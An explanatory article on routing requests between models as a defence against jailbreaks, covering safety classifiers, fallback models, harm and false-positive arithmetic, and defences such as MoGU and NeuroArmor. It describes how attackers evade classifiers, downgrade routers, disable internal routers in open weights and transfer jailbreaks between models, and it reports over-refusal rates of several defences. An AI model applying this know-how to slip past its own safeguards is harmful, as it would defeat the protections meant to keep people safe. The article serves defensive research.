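# Routing Queries to Different Models as a Defence Against Jailbreaks, and What It Costs

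## How routing can defend against jailbreaks, and how to count its costs

Model routing means keeping several AI models behind one service and choosing which one answers each request. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, adopted it mainly to save money. Some now also use it for safety, by sending requests that look dangerous to a different model. OpenAI does this in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and Anthropic does it with its Claude Fable models.

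A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it gives output its safeguards should prevent. Developers train their models to refuse help with tasks such as writing malware or culturing a pathogen, but a cleverly worded request can get past that training. Many jailbreaks unlock one narrow behaviour, but a universal jailbreak, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues define it in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), gets past the safeguards on most of the target questions in a whole domain, such as chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, which is why developers add protections outside the model.

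One such protection is the safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that reads a request, or a partly written answer, estimates how likely it is to be harmful, and flags the request if the estimate passes a threshold. The simplest response to a flag is to refuse, but a router makes another response possible. *Doing More with Less*, a survey of routing by Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues, defines a router as a component that receives a text and decides which of several candidates should process it next. In a safety system, the router can simply send unflagged requests to the strong model and flagged requests to a fallback model.

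### One request, from arrival to answer

The classifier may check more than the question a user types. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that Claude's checks cover everything the model reads, including files, saved memory and web search results. Text the user never wrote, such as an error log a programmer pastes in when asking for help, can therefore trigger a switch.

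The check can run before the strong model starts or alongside it. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the parallel arrangement, in which the assistant and the guard model receive the prompt at the same time and the guard's label determines whether the conversation continues. Running an accurate classifier on all traffic takes a lot of computation, so Anthropic and OpenAI both work in stages. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the strong model already computes while processing text, so it adds almost no computation. During a month's trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second, more computationally intensive classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05% of queries. False positives at the first stage do users little harm because they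 only trigger the second check. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at roughly 1%, compared with 23.7% for the company's first generation of classifiers.

If nothing passes the threshold, the strong model begins to answer and the checking continues. Some harmful exchanges only become recognisable at this point, because an attacker may split a request into harmless-looking fragments, or get the answer in substitute words, so that neither the prompt nor the answer looks harmful alone. Cunningham and colleagues therefore had one classifier read the growing answer together with its prompt. Human testers found 0.0089 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries against that version, compared with 0.0187 against separate checks of prompt and answer. The counts behind those rates are small (2 and 13), but the difference is in the expected direction.

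A flag can come before the answer begins or partway through it. According to Anthropic's guide for software developers, *Refusals and fallback*, when a developer has turned fallback on, the system declines some categories of request and runs others on a fallback model. The response names the model that answered. The fallback model has its own safeguards and may refuse too. For about an hour after a switch, the service sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model, a practice the guide calls sticky routing.

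### Weaker, more careful, or built differently

Downward routing sends a risky request to a less capable model, so that any harmful answer is less useful. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes automated monitors that look for suspicious activity and move high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the same rationale for its fallback, that the weaker model cannot help a malicious user as much. This protection holds even if the fallback model answers everything, as long as it is weaker at the dangerous task.

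Upward routing sends the request to a model that reasons more or has better training for such cases. It relies on the second model to recognise the danger and respond safely, because a harmful answer from that model could be at least as useful to an attacker as one from the first. ChatGPT handles some sensitive conversations this way. For a person in distress, this makes more sense than routing to a weaker model, since the harm there comes from poor judgement and hardly at all from expert knowledge.

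Some researchers also hope that an attack tuned to one model will fail on a second model with a different architecture, which strictly means the way a network's layers work and pass information along. Deployed systems seldom switch architectures in this sense. They usually switch between models from the same company, and OpenAI and Anthropic describe the difference between the two models in terms of capability. The word "router" is also ambiguous, because many single models contain one. In a mixture-of-experts model, as Varangot-Reille and colleagues explain, an internal gate selects among subnetworks that the developer trained together. A router that chooses between models operates outside them.

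A developer can also keep the same model and change how it behaves. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is trained so that the company can make it refuse more dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful purposes, from users flagged as potentially high risk.

Safety routing shares much of its machinery with routing for cost, but the two can pull in opposite directions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, describe a common cost-saving rule. The router estimates the probability that the strong model would answer a query *q* better than the cheap one, and compares it with a threshold α that the operator sets:

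send *q* to the strong model if P(strong model wins | *q*) ≥ α; otherwise send it to the cheap model.

Raising α saves money and lowers quality. A safety router also compares a score with a threshold, but its score is the estimated probability of harm, and it sends *q* to the strong model only if that probability is below the threshold. A cost router will therefore send a hard virology question to the strong model, while a safety router may well send it to the weak one.

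A cost router can also assume that its users want the best answer available, while a safety router has to work against some of them. If a cost router's cheap model has weaker safeguards, an attacker can make a dangerous request look easy so that the router sends it to that model. OpenAI's GPT-5 router was found to have this weakness. Manipulating a router into choosing a model with weaker safeguards is called a downgrade attack.

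### How much harm gets through

Let *N* be the number of harmful requests and *d* the share of them that the classifier detects. Let *S* and *W* be the harm per answer from the strong model and the fallback model, and *r* the share of flagged harmful requests that the fallback model refuses. The expected harm is then

*H* = *N*[(1 − *d*)*S* + *d*(1 − *r*)*W*]

The term (1 − *d*)*S* covers the requests that the classifier misses and the strong model answers. The term *d*(1 − *r*)*W* covers those that the classifier flags and the fallback model answers. Refusing every flagged request is the special case *r* = 1.

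*S* and *W* should measure uplift, which is how much a model helps someone cause harm beyond the help they could get elsewhere. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks takes this approach, scoring how far an output takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have access to. Measured this way, *W* can be close to zero even when the fallback model answers in full, if a freely available model would have given the same answer. Both values also fall as freely available models improve.

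A hypothetical service receives 1,000,000 requests, 1,000 of them harmful. Its classifier detects 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. An answer to a harmful request does 1 unit of harm if it comes from the strong model and 0.3 units if it comes from the fallback. The strong model solves 80% of harmless tasks, and the fallback solves 70%.

| Treatment of flagged requests (invented figures) | Expected harm | Solved harmless tasks lost |
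|---|---|---|
| No defence: the strong model answers | 1,000 | 0 |
| Refusal | 50 | about 16,000 |
| Fallback model that refuses nothing (*r* = 0) | 335 | about 2,000 |
| Fallback model that refuses 80% of harmful requests (*r* = 80%) | 107 | about 2,000 |

The classifier misses 50 harmful requests, which cause 50 units of harm in every defended case. The other 950 add 950 × 0.3 = 285 units if the fallback model answers them all, and 57 if it refuses four in five. The classifier also wrongly flags 2% of the 999,000 harmless requests, or 19,980. Refusing these loses the 80% that the strong model would have solved, while sending them to the fallback model, which solves 70%, loses only 10%.

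Refusal is the safest option, but it gives up about 14,000 tasks that fallback would have saved. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends heavily on *r*. A fallback model that refuses nothing adds one unit of harm for every 49 tasks it saves, while one with *r* = 80% adds one unit for every 245. The choice also depends on how serious the harm is. A unit of harm could be a stolen password or progress towards an epidemic, so a company could reasonably choose fallback in one field and refusal in another.

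The same formula applies to upward routing, but *r* matters more. If the second model is as capable as the first (*W* = 1), it has to refuse 94% of the harmful requests that reach it to match the 107 in the last row.

### Who pays for false positives

In the invented service, the classifier flags 20,930 requests, of which only 950, about 4.5%, are harmful. This share is low mostly because harmful requests are rare, so it doesn't by itself show that the classifier is bad. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) describes the general effect, the base-rate fallacy, in which even a detector with high nominal performance produces many false alarms when malicious cases are rare.

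Measured detectors can do worse. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines a related problem, detecting AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector ranked cases well, scoring 0.879 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But when attacks made up 2% of cases and the threshold was meant to catch 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If attacks made up 0.1% of cases, as in the invented service, only 0.4% of alerts would be true, according to the paper's formula.

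The share of alerts that are true also depends on the mix of harmless cases. At the 2% rate, 11.7% of that detector's alerts were true when the harmless cases were ordinary ones, and 3.9% when they were all hard cases. In a routed system, the hard cases come from particular people, such as security engineers and toxicologists, whose honest work resembles misuse. A flat false-positive rate of 2% hides how unevenly the false alarms fall on them. These people probably also lose more per switch than the invented ten-point gap suggests, because the developer chose the fallback model for being weaker in their field. A good fallback would be much worse than the main model at harmful tasks but nearly as good at closely related harmless ones, which may not be possible in a subject like virology.

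Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic describes a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers flag so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. A wider margin raises both *d* and the false-positive rate.

The figures for lost tasks are rough in other ways too. Sticky routing can extend a single mistake over a conversation. If every false positive sent four more harmless requests to the fallback model, the loss in the example would grow from about 2,000 tasks to about 10,000. Refusal may lose fewer than 16,000 tasks, since some users will reword the question or ask another model. The last row of the table also assumes that a fallback model which refuses 80% of harmful requests refuses no harmless ones, which is optimistic.

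### Where the delay comes from

Users also lose time. For a flagged request that the fallback model answers from the beginning,

added delay = *c* + *g* + (*t*<sub>W</sub> − *t*<sub>S</sub>)

where *c* is the time spent waiting for classification, *g* the time the strong model spent writing before the block, and *t*<sub>W</sub> and *t*<sub>S</sub> the times that the fallback and the strong model need for a full answer. An unflagged request pays only *c*.

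Classification can be quick. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds per call and 57 to 61 milliseconds at the 90th percentile, excluding network time. Checks made during the answer add more delay if the writing pauses for them. In the tests of *SentGuard* (2026), a single check after the finished answer added 36 milliseconds, and sixteen checks that each halted the writing added 576. When the checks overlapped with the writing, they added 102.5 milliseconds in total, even with a model too fast for the guard to keep up. According to *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a guard that scores each token, or word fragment, while the model produces the next one adds delay only when it is slower than the model. However, with *ADTGuard* (2026), which also checks during writing, the first token of an answer to a 1,000-token prompt arrived after 127 milliseconds instead of 104, and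 the whole answer took about 12% longer.

A late block uses far more time and tokens. The guarded model in the *ADTGuard* tests wrote a token about every 21 milliseconds, so a block after 500 tokens would come about 10.5 seconds into the answer. That is more than 400 times as long as the median classification call in *Persona Guardrail*. Under the rules in Anthropic's guide, if the text appears on screen as the model writes it, the fallback model continues from where the strong model stopped. If the service delivers answers whole, it drops the partial text and the fallback model starts again. The developer pays for the blocked tokens in both cases.

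An early block wastes less, but the user still sees nothing until the strong model's attempt has ended and the fallback model has started. Similarly, for routing meant to save money, Varangot-Reille and colleagues note that choosing a model before generating any answer keeps delay low, while trying models in sequence can mean paying for several answers to one question. Sticky routing avoids repeating the wait for the fallback model on each later turn, but it keeps the user on the weaker model.

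### Attackers who adjust to the defence

The formula treats *d* as fixed, but in practice it depends on the attacker. A test on a fixed list of known jailbreaks measures how well a classifier catches attacks that predate it. An adaptive attacker knows of the defence and changes the attack until something works.

The two kinds of test can give very different results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and related attacks, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap for Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, when it protected the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. The classifier cut the success rate of direct harmful requests from 26%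 to 3%. Against an automated attacker that revised its prompts after each response, it lowered the rate only from 98% to 97.9%, and against another automated attacker from 50% to 40%. Results varied by model, and with Kimi K3 behind the same classifier, the second attacker's rate fell from 28% to 16%.

Researchers grade attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker can inspect the system's internals, including its parameters. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme for routers, a gray-box attacker sees only the router's scores, and a box-free attacker knows nothing about the router. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) instead grades attackers by what they know about the defence. A defence-unaware attacker designs attacks for the undefended model, a defence-aware one knows that some protection exists, and a rule-aware one knows exactly how it works. The researchers acknowledge that their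 experiments test only the defence-unaware attacker. A low attack success rate in such a test is only weak evidence about *d* when attackers adapt to the defence.

Users of a commercial service normally start near the ignorant end of these scales, but they can learn. A label naming the model that answered helps honest users, but it also lets an attacker see after each attempt whether the classifier fired. If attempts were independent and the classifier caught 95% of them, an attacker who tried fourteen times would have a better than even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and companies try to make them costly. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, and says this is meant to disrupt attempts to get around its safeguards at scale.

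Some classifiers can withstand sustained attack. Testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system of Cunningham and colleagues and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. This is much better evidence than a test on a fixed list, though experts working outside the company's bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for an earlier version, using automated tools and considerable effort. Cunningham and colleagues also found that evading a classifier can make the model's answers less accurate. Two attacks that disguise requests and answers cut the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 on a test of advanced science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. In the formula, this lowers *S* for the requests that get through, by an amount that depends on the attack.

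If adaptive attackers cut detection in the invented service from 95% to 50%, harm would be 500 units with refusal, 530 with a fallback model at *r* = 80%, and 650 with a fallback model that refuses nothing. Most of the harm would then come from requests that never reached the fallback model, and the choice of that model would matter much less. Instead of evading the classifier, attackers can also jailbreak the fallback model. If *r* falls from 80% to zero while detection stays at 95%, harm rises from 107 units to 335, so a test of a routed system has to include attacks on both the classifier and the fallback model.

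## MoGU and its successors: routing between a helpful and a cautious version of one model

A router can also work inside a single model, blending a version that complies with a version that refuses as the model writes its answer. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed such a design in *MoGU*, short for Mixing of Glad and Unwilling Responders. They argued that existing defences made models refuse too many harmless requests. A router that outputs weights can give some weight to both versions when a request is borderline, whereas a classifier that can only label requests harmful or harmless has to pick one.

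Both versions come from the same model and have roughly the same knowledge, so MoGU gets none of the protection that a weaker fallback model provides. In the formula for expected harm, *W* is about as large as *S*, and the defence depends almost entirely on refusal.

### Training two extremes and a router between them

Du and colleagues started with 600 instructions, half of them harmless and half taken from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. They paired each instruction with one answer that complies and one that refuses. They trained the two variants with LoRA, a method that keeps the original model's parameters fixed and trains small extra matrices. In each layer, these matrices adjust the output projection, the last step of attention, the mechanism that combines information from different parts of the text.

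The glad variant learns to comply with harmful instructions, and the unwilling variant learns to refuse harmless ones. The original model already complies with most harmless requests and refuses many harmful ones, so these opposite pairings are what push each variant to its extreme. The losses use cross-entropy (CE), which is low when the model assigns a high probability to a given answer:

*L*<sub>glad</sub> = average of CE(comply, given a harmful request) ÷ CE(refuse, given a harmful request)

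*L*<sub>unwilling</sub> = average of CE(refuse, given a harmless request) ÷ CE(comply, given a harmless request)

Lowering either ratio makes the wanted answer more likely relative to the unwanted one.

Next, the researchers froze both variants and trained the router. In every layer, two small networks read the activations, the numbers that the model computes while processing text. For each token, one network outputs a weight between 0 and 1 for the glad variant, and the other does the same for the unwilling variant. The layer then passes on the mixture

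*o* = *w*<sub>glad</sub> × *o*<sub>glad</sub> + *w*<sub>unwilling</sub> × *o*<sub>unwilling</sub>

where *o*<sub>glad</sub> and *o*<sub>unwilling</sub> are the outputs of the two variants at that point.

The router's training loss has two terms. The first is ordinary cross-entropy, which rewards complying with harmless requests and refusing harmful ones. The second applies directly to the weights. It is |1 − *w*<sub>glad</sub>| + |*w*<sub>unwilling</sub>| for a harmless request and |*w*<sub>glad</sub>| + |1 − *w*<sub>unwilling</sub>| for a harmful one. Du and colleagues multiplied this second term by two.

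Suppose that one number in a layer's output is 1.4 in the glad variant and 0.4 in the unwilling one. With invented weights, the mixture would be:

| Request (invented figures) | *w*<sub>glad</sub> | *w*<sub>unwilling</sub> | Mixed output | Loss on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.2 |
| Harmful, recognised | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| Harmful, mistaken for harmless | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.30 | 1.8 |

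The real system does this for thousands of numbers in every layer. The two weights don't have to add up to 1, but the second loss pushes one towards 1 and the other towards 0. Removing this loss raised the average attack success rate on one model, Vicuna, from 2.4% to 33.4%.

MoGU uses its helpful and cautious versions only for the first five tokens of an answer, and the original model writes the rest. This saves time and relies on earlier findings that an answer that opens with a refusal usually stays harmless. But an attack only has to get past those five tokens before the original, undefended model takes over.

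A routing mistake may also be worse than having no router, because the request then goes largely to a variant trained to comply with harmful instructions. Some of the results below are consistent with this.

### Results on the models of 2024

In their main tests, Du and colleagues tried five kinds of jailbreak on Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon, three open models with about 7 billion parameters each. AutoDAN and GCG search automatically for wording that works, PAIR uses a language model to refine its prompts, and the other two wrap the request in prepared text. The tests compared MoGU with seven other defences. The closest of these to the systems described earlier is a classifier that refuses flagged requests. MoGU's two strongest competitors were ICD, which puts examples of safe behaviour in the prompt, and SafeDecoding, which makes refusal words more likely as the model writes its answer.

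Each cell gives the average attack success rate over the five jailbreaks, followed by the share of 800 harmless requests that the model refused.

| Defence | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% / 14.0% | 46.6% / 3.6% | 70.6% / 3.1% |
| Classifier and refusal | 1.2% / 20.1% | 16.2% / 10.5% | 28.8% / 10.1% |
| ICD | 0% / 92.3% | 37.6% / 2.1% | 2.4% / 16.9% |
| SafeDecoding | 0.8% / 53.6% | 16.0% / 39.5% | 1.0% / 97.1% |
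| MoGU | 0.5% / 16.5% | 3.2% / 2.05% (probably 20.5%) | 11.0% / 4.9% |

MoGU avoided the worst losses of usefulness, though it was not always the safest defence. GPT-4 rated the quality of answers to harmless requests from 1 to 5. With MoGU, the average stayed at 3.87 on Llama 2, and fell from 3.03 to 3.02 on Falcon and from 3.89 to 3.68 on Vicuna. SafeDecoding cut Falcon's average to 1.33.

The published refusal rate of 2.05% for MoGU on Vicuna is probably a misprint for 20.5%. A rate of 2.05% would mean 16.4 refusals out of 800, whereas 20.5% would be exactly 164, and every other refusal rate in the comparison corresponds to a whole number of refusals. *MoGU V2* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, also reports a rate of 22.9% for the original MoGU on Vicuna, compared with 5.8% without a defence. If the true figure was about 20%, MoGU refused roughly twice as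 many harmless requests as the simple classifier did on that model. It still stopped far more attacks than the classifier, but the claim that it preserves usefulness would hold for at most two of the three models.

The defence was also weaker on harmful requests from a source other than its training data. On Falcon, it cut the success of plain harmful requests from 55.9% to 0.9% when they came from parts of AdvBench not used in training, but only from 23.5% to 17.5% when they came from another collection. On Dolphin, a model without a safety review, it cut success on that second collection from 93% to 65.5%. On Baichuan 2, success rose from zero to 7.5%, which is consistent with the router sometimes favouring the glad variant by mistake.

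The researchers' method of counting successful attacks adds further uncertainty. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of phrases, such as apologies and references to illegality, so a harmful answer with a warning attached could count as a refusal. By this count, AutoDAN succeeded 32% of the time against undefended Vicuna, yet GPT-4 rated the answers' average harmfulness at 4.74 out of 5. With MoGU, the success rate fell to 8% and the average harmfulness to 1.80. Because scores run from 1 to 5, an average of 1.80 means that GPT-4 rated at least 20% of the answers as at least somewhat harmful.

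Phrase matching can also count failed attacks as successes. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks written in languages with little training data. The measured success rate was 96.0% with phrase matching, but only 2.7% when judged by a language model following stricter scoring instructions.

MoGU added about 274 million parameters to Llama 2, or 3.9% of the total. Because the router runs for only five tokens, the added computation should be small for long answers.

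### What later work changed

In the 2025 version, Du and colleagues halved the added parameters by putting routers only in the later half of the model's layers. They chose those layers after testing how well a simple classifier could tell harmful from harmless requests using each layer's activations, because it did consistently well in that half. They also trained parts of the attention mechanism together with the router, so that the activations and the router could adapt to each other.

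This cut refusals of harmless requests from 22.9% to 6.8% on Vicuna and from 31% to 10.5% on Qwen2-7B, a newer model. The original MoGU had also reduced a reasoning model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 90.4% to 78.6%, and the new version brought it back to 89.6%. Evidently, a router that handles only a few tokens can still damage a long chain of reasoning, because everything that follows builds on those tokens.

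Security improved less evenly. On Mistral, the average attack success rate over seven test sets was 35.1% without a defence, 17.7% with the original MoGU and 8.3% with the new version. But PAIR still succeeded 46% of the time, down from 60% without a defence. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, the original MoGU raised the success rate of one set of plain harmful requests from 5% to 62.5%, and the new version reduced it only to 12.5%. These figures again come from phrase matching, so some of the responses counted as successes may be useless text.

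The comparison with other defences is also dated. *SoK* (2026), a survey that retested many defences, found that ICD let through 20.2% of attack attempts on Llama 3.1 and SafeDecoding 17.6%, averaged over nine types of attack. Both had near-perfect scores on Llama 2, although the attacks and the method of judging were different. ICD and SafeDecoding also had over-refusal rates of only 7.2% and 6.4% in the survey, compared with 8.0% for no defence. The extreme refusal rates that motivated MoGU may therefore have depended heavily on the models of the time.

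*UpSafe°C* (2025) describes another way to build routers into a model's layers. The method finds the layers where harmful and harmless requests are easiest to tell apart and copies part of each to make "safety experts", which a router learns to activate for harmful prompts. This is closer to an ordinary mixture-of-experts model than MoGU is, because the experts are extra components within a layer, whereas MoGU uses two opposed versions of the whole model.

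### Choosing a defence to suit the attack

A router can also choose between defences rather than between versions of a model. *AutoJailbreak* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes a design of this kind, called a mixture of defenders. A language model first sorts prompts into benign and malicious, and the benign ones go straight to the main model. It then sorts the malicious ones by type, such as attacks that add a strange string of characters to a request and attacks that hide the request in a story or a set of instructions.

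The defence expert for added strings corrects spelling and syntax and uses random sampling to strip out the string. The expert for disguised requests summarises the prompt and analyses its intention. Either expert produces two rewritten prompts, and the main model answers both. A filter then removes harmful answers, and another language model picks the better of the two. A flagged request needs two full answers and several further model calls, which probably makes this the slowest of the three designs.

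Lu and colleagues tested it with 96 harmful requests on eight models. The success rate of their own strongest attacks fell from 80.2% to zero on GPT-4, from 99% to 1.1% on Vicuna, and from 99% to 12.6% on Qwen. On Qwen, summarising the prompt worked better by itself, lowering the rate to 7.3%.

The results support the idea that different attacks need different defences. Correcting the spelling cut the success rate of GCG's added strings on Llama 2 from 100% to 3.6%. But on Vicuna, prompts that set up a false role or rules for the model still succeeded 55.4% of the time after correction.

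It is less clear that the sorting itself caused the improvement. Against those role and rule prompts on Vicuna, none of the four rewriting methods alone got below 54%, but the full system reached 0.5%. Picking the right pair of methods is unlikely to explain so large a drop, so most of it probably came from the filter on finished answers. Lu and colleagues compared the full system with its rewriting methods but not with the filter alone. Their main experiments also tested only harmful requests, so they don't show how often the sorter classifies an honest user as an attacker.

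### Refusal or recovery

*NeuroArmor* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) again works inside the model, and adds a second kind of response to suspicious prompts. A refusal branch handles malicious requests, and a "helpful recovery" branch handles harmless ones that only look dangerous.

For each prompt, the system prepares three safe variants on the same topic, such as an analysis of the risks or a request for a lawful alternative. It runs the model on the prompt and on the variants and compares their activations at one layer. If the prompt's activations lie unusually far from those of the variants, or other warning signs appear, the system intervenes by changing the activations while the model writes. One such change is

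*h*′ = (1 − β)*h* + β*μ*

where *h* is the prompt's activation vector after a small push in a direction associated with safety, and *μ* is the average for the safe variants. The default β is 0.28, and it rises for more suspicious prompts. The arithmetic resembles MoGU's mixture, but the target comes from the prompt at hand and needs no specially trained refusing model.

On Llama 3 8B, NeuroArmor reduced the success rate of 2,416 jailbreak prompts from 41.6% to 1.6%. It also reduced the share of 2,925 harmless prompts that the model blocked, from 30.3% to 22.1%. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 let through 26.6% of the jailbreak prompts but blocked only 9.6% of the harmless ones. A jailbreak counted as successful here if the system did not block the answer. When GPT-4 judged whether answers were actually harmful, NeuroArmor still reduced the success rate, from 25.7% to 0.9%.

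Blocking 22.1% of harmless prompts would be intolerable on ordinary traffic, but nearly half of these prompts came from a test designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. On that test, 47.8% of prompts were blocked with NeuroArmor and 65.4% without it. On the largest set of easier prompts, NeuroArmor blocked 0.4%. People whose work resembles misuse would still get most of the unnecessary refusals. Part of the reason may be that most prompts have no stored variants, so the system picks their templates by checking for words associated with attacks, which security engineers use every day.

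Lin and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed:

| Version of NeuroArmor on Llama 3 | Attack success | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.6% | 22.1% |
| Detection without intervention | 39.4% | 33.4% |
| Intervention on every prompt | 0% | 100% |
| Detection without safe variants | 30.3% | 34.3% |
| Detection by a single measure | 6.0% | 50.8% |
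| Intervention by a single fixed push | 23.5% | 35.3% |

Intervening on every prompt stops every attack but makes the model useless, so the defence needs a detector to keep the model usable. The detector also has to be accurate, because a cruder one more than doubles the number of harmless prompts blocked. The version that detects but never intervenes should match the undefended model exactly, but it differs by two to three points on both measures, so differences of that size elsewhere in the table probably mean little.

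The table does not isolate the effect of choosing between the two branches, because no version keeps the detector but refuses every flagged prompt. The full system blocks fewer harmless prompts than the undefended model, which is better evidence for the recovery branch because a defence that only added refusals could not do this.

The process took 1.20 times as long as ordinary generation, mostly because of the extra runs to collect activations. Scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming did not change, because the detector never flagged their questions. Intervening at the second-to-last layer instead of the last raised attack success to 10.3% but lowered the share of harmless prompts blocked to 6.0%. Both figures are lower than Llama Guard 3's, and a service with many honest users in sensitive fields might prefer that setting.

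### Access to the weights, and attackers who know the defence

MoGU and NeuroArmor both read and change a model's activations, so only someone who runs the model and controls its weights can install them. A company can install them in its own models, but a developer who rents access to a closed model cannot. The mixture of defenders operates only on prompts and answers, so it doesn't need access to the model's weights or activations.

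The first two designs also offer little protection once an attacker has the weights, because anyone who downloads an open model can switch off a router inside it. With MoGU, they could also give the glad variant full weight and get a model trained to comply. These defences therefore make sense for a hosted service, where users can send prompts but cannot modify the system.

Only the NeuroArmor paper reports tests against an adaptive attacker. The two MoGU papers use standard attacks and describe none tuned to the router. Lu and colleagues built their own stronger attacks but do not report tuning them to the mixture of defenders.

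Lin and colleagues tried four attacks designed with the detector in mind. The strongest used access to the model's internals to search for small changes to a prompt that would keep the detector's measurements looking normal. It succeeded 15.6% of the time on Llama 3 and 21.8% on Gemma 2, compared with 1.6% and 1.9% for the fixed set of jailbreaks. An attack spread over several turns of conversation reached 13.5% and 18.9%. The strongest attack is harder to carry out without the model's weights, but a version developed on a different model still succeeded 10.1% of the time on Llama 3. The detector's designers devised these attacks themselves, and a determined outside team might well do better, as Nasr and colleagues did against other published defences.

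## Different architectures: does an attack on one model fail on another?

The idea of sending a suspicious prompt to a different architecture has an early relative in the system that Chen, Paliwal and Yan (2023) proposed in *Jailbreaker in Jail*. They borrowed the moving-target defence from computer security, in which a system keeps changing its configuration so that attackers can't prepare for it. Their system sent each query to eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, Google Bard and four copies or sizes of Llama 2, and gave every answer a score:

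score = quality − α × toxicity

Here α sets how heavily toxicity counts. The system discarded answers below a threshold and picked one of the rest at random.

Chen and colleagues reported that attack success fell from 37.5% to zero and refusals from 50% to zero. But they used only four adversarial prompts, and each starting figure comes from the prompt with the highest rate on that measure. Over all four prompts, 5 of the 32 answers were malicious, or about 16%. Picking among those answers at random would have given the same rate, so the improvement must have come from the filter. The method also had to generate eight complete answers for every query.

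### Four designs, and why they might differ

Most language models are transformers. A standard transformer writes one token at a time and uses attention to draw on all the text before it. Mixture-of-experts models, which use a gate to choose among subnetworks, are usually transformers too. A state-space model, such as Mamba, compresses the text so far into a fixed-size summary that it updates with each token. Hybrids such as Jamba combine state-space layers with attention layers.

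A diffusion language model, by contrast, starts from an answer made entirely of blanks and predicts all of them at once (Li, Nie and colleagues, *DiffuGuard*, 2025). It keeps the predictions with the highest confidence, blanks out the others, and repeats until the answer is complete.

Switching architecture could help because some attacks are closely fitted to one model. GCG, for example, fits the strings it adds to prompts to a particular model's parameters. Such a string may not affect a model with different parameters, let alone one that generates text in a different order.

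An attack on one model may also work on another, because most models learn from similar text and may come to represent it in similar ways. Many jailbreaks also rely on the meaning of the prompt, for example by using a false role or a fictional setting, and any model capable enough to be useful will follow them.

### How well jailbreaks transfer

A jailbreak transfers if a prompt made for one model also works on another. *AnchorRep* (2026) assumes an attacker who has full access to a source model, prepares the prompt there, and never queries the target while doing so. An attacker using a routed service is less limited, because they can test prompts on the service itself.

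Attacks made for one model often worked on other early chatbots. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which GCG strings made for two open models succeeded more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% on GPT-4 and Claude 1. In later tests in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), prompts were on average half as successful on another model as on the original, though this varied widely between models.

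Some attacks also transfer from one architecture to another. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) describes an attack on AI agents that was trained against Qwen2.5. Without further training, it succeeded 57.8% of the time on DeepSeek V3.1 and 56.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it was much less successful on some other model families. DeepSeek V3.1 is a mixture-of-experts model and the open Qwen2.5 models are standard transformers, so the difference in architecture did not stop the attack.

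In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (also titled *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*), Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied what makes transfer likely. They applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests and ran the resulting 10,329 prompts on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful they were. A prompt's strength was its average score on the source model. The prompt succeeded on the target model if its best score there was at least 0.5.

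They then measured how similarly each pair of models represented 10,000 harmless prompts. For every prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in each model. The similarity of two models was

similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models ÷ neighbour pairs found in either model

so it would be 1 if both models grouped the prompts identically. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. "Transfer" here means how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on the other, so the result is about which prompts carry over and doesn't give the share that do.

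Angell and colleagues also changed the similarity between models directly, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to harmless requests. Similarity rose in all three pairs, in one case from 0.28 to 0.42, and jailbreaks that were strong against the imitating model then worked better on the model it imitated. An attacker could therefore train a better model to practise on without sending the target any harmful requests.

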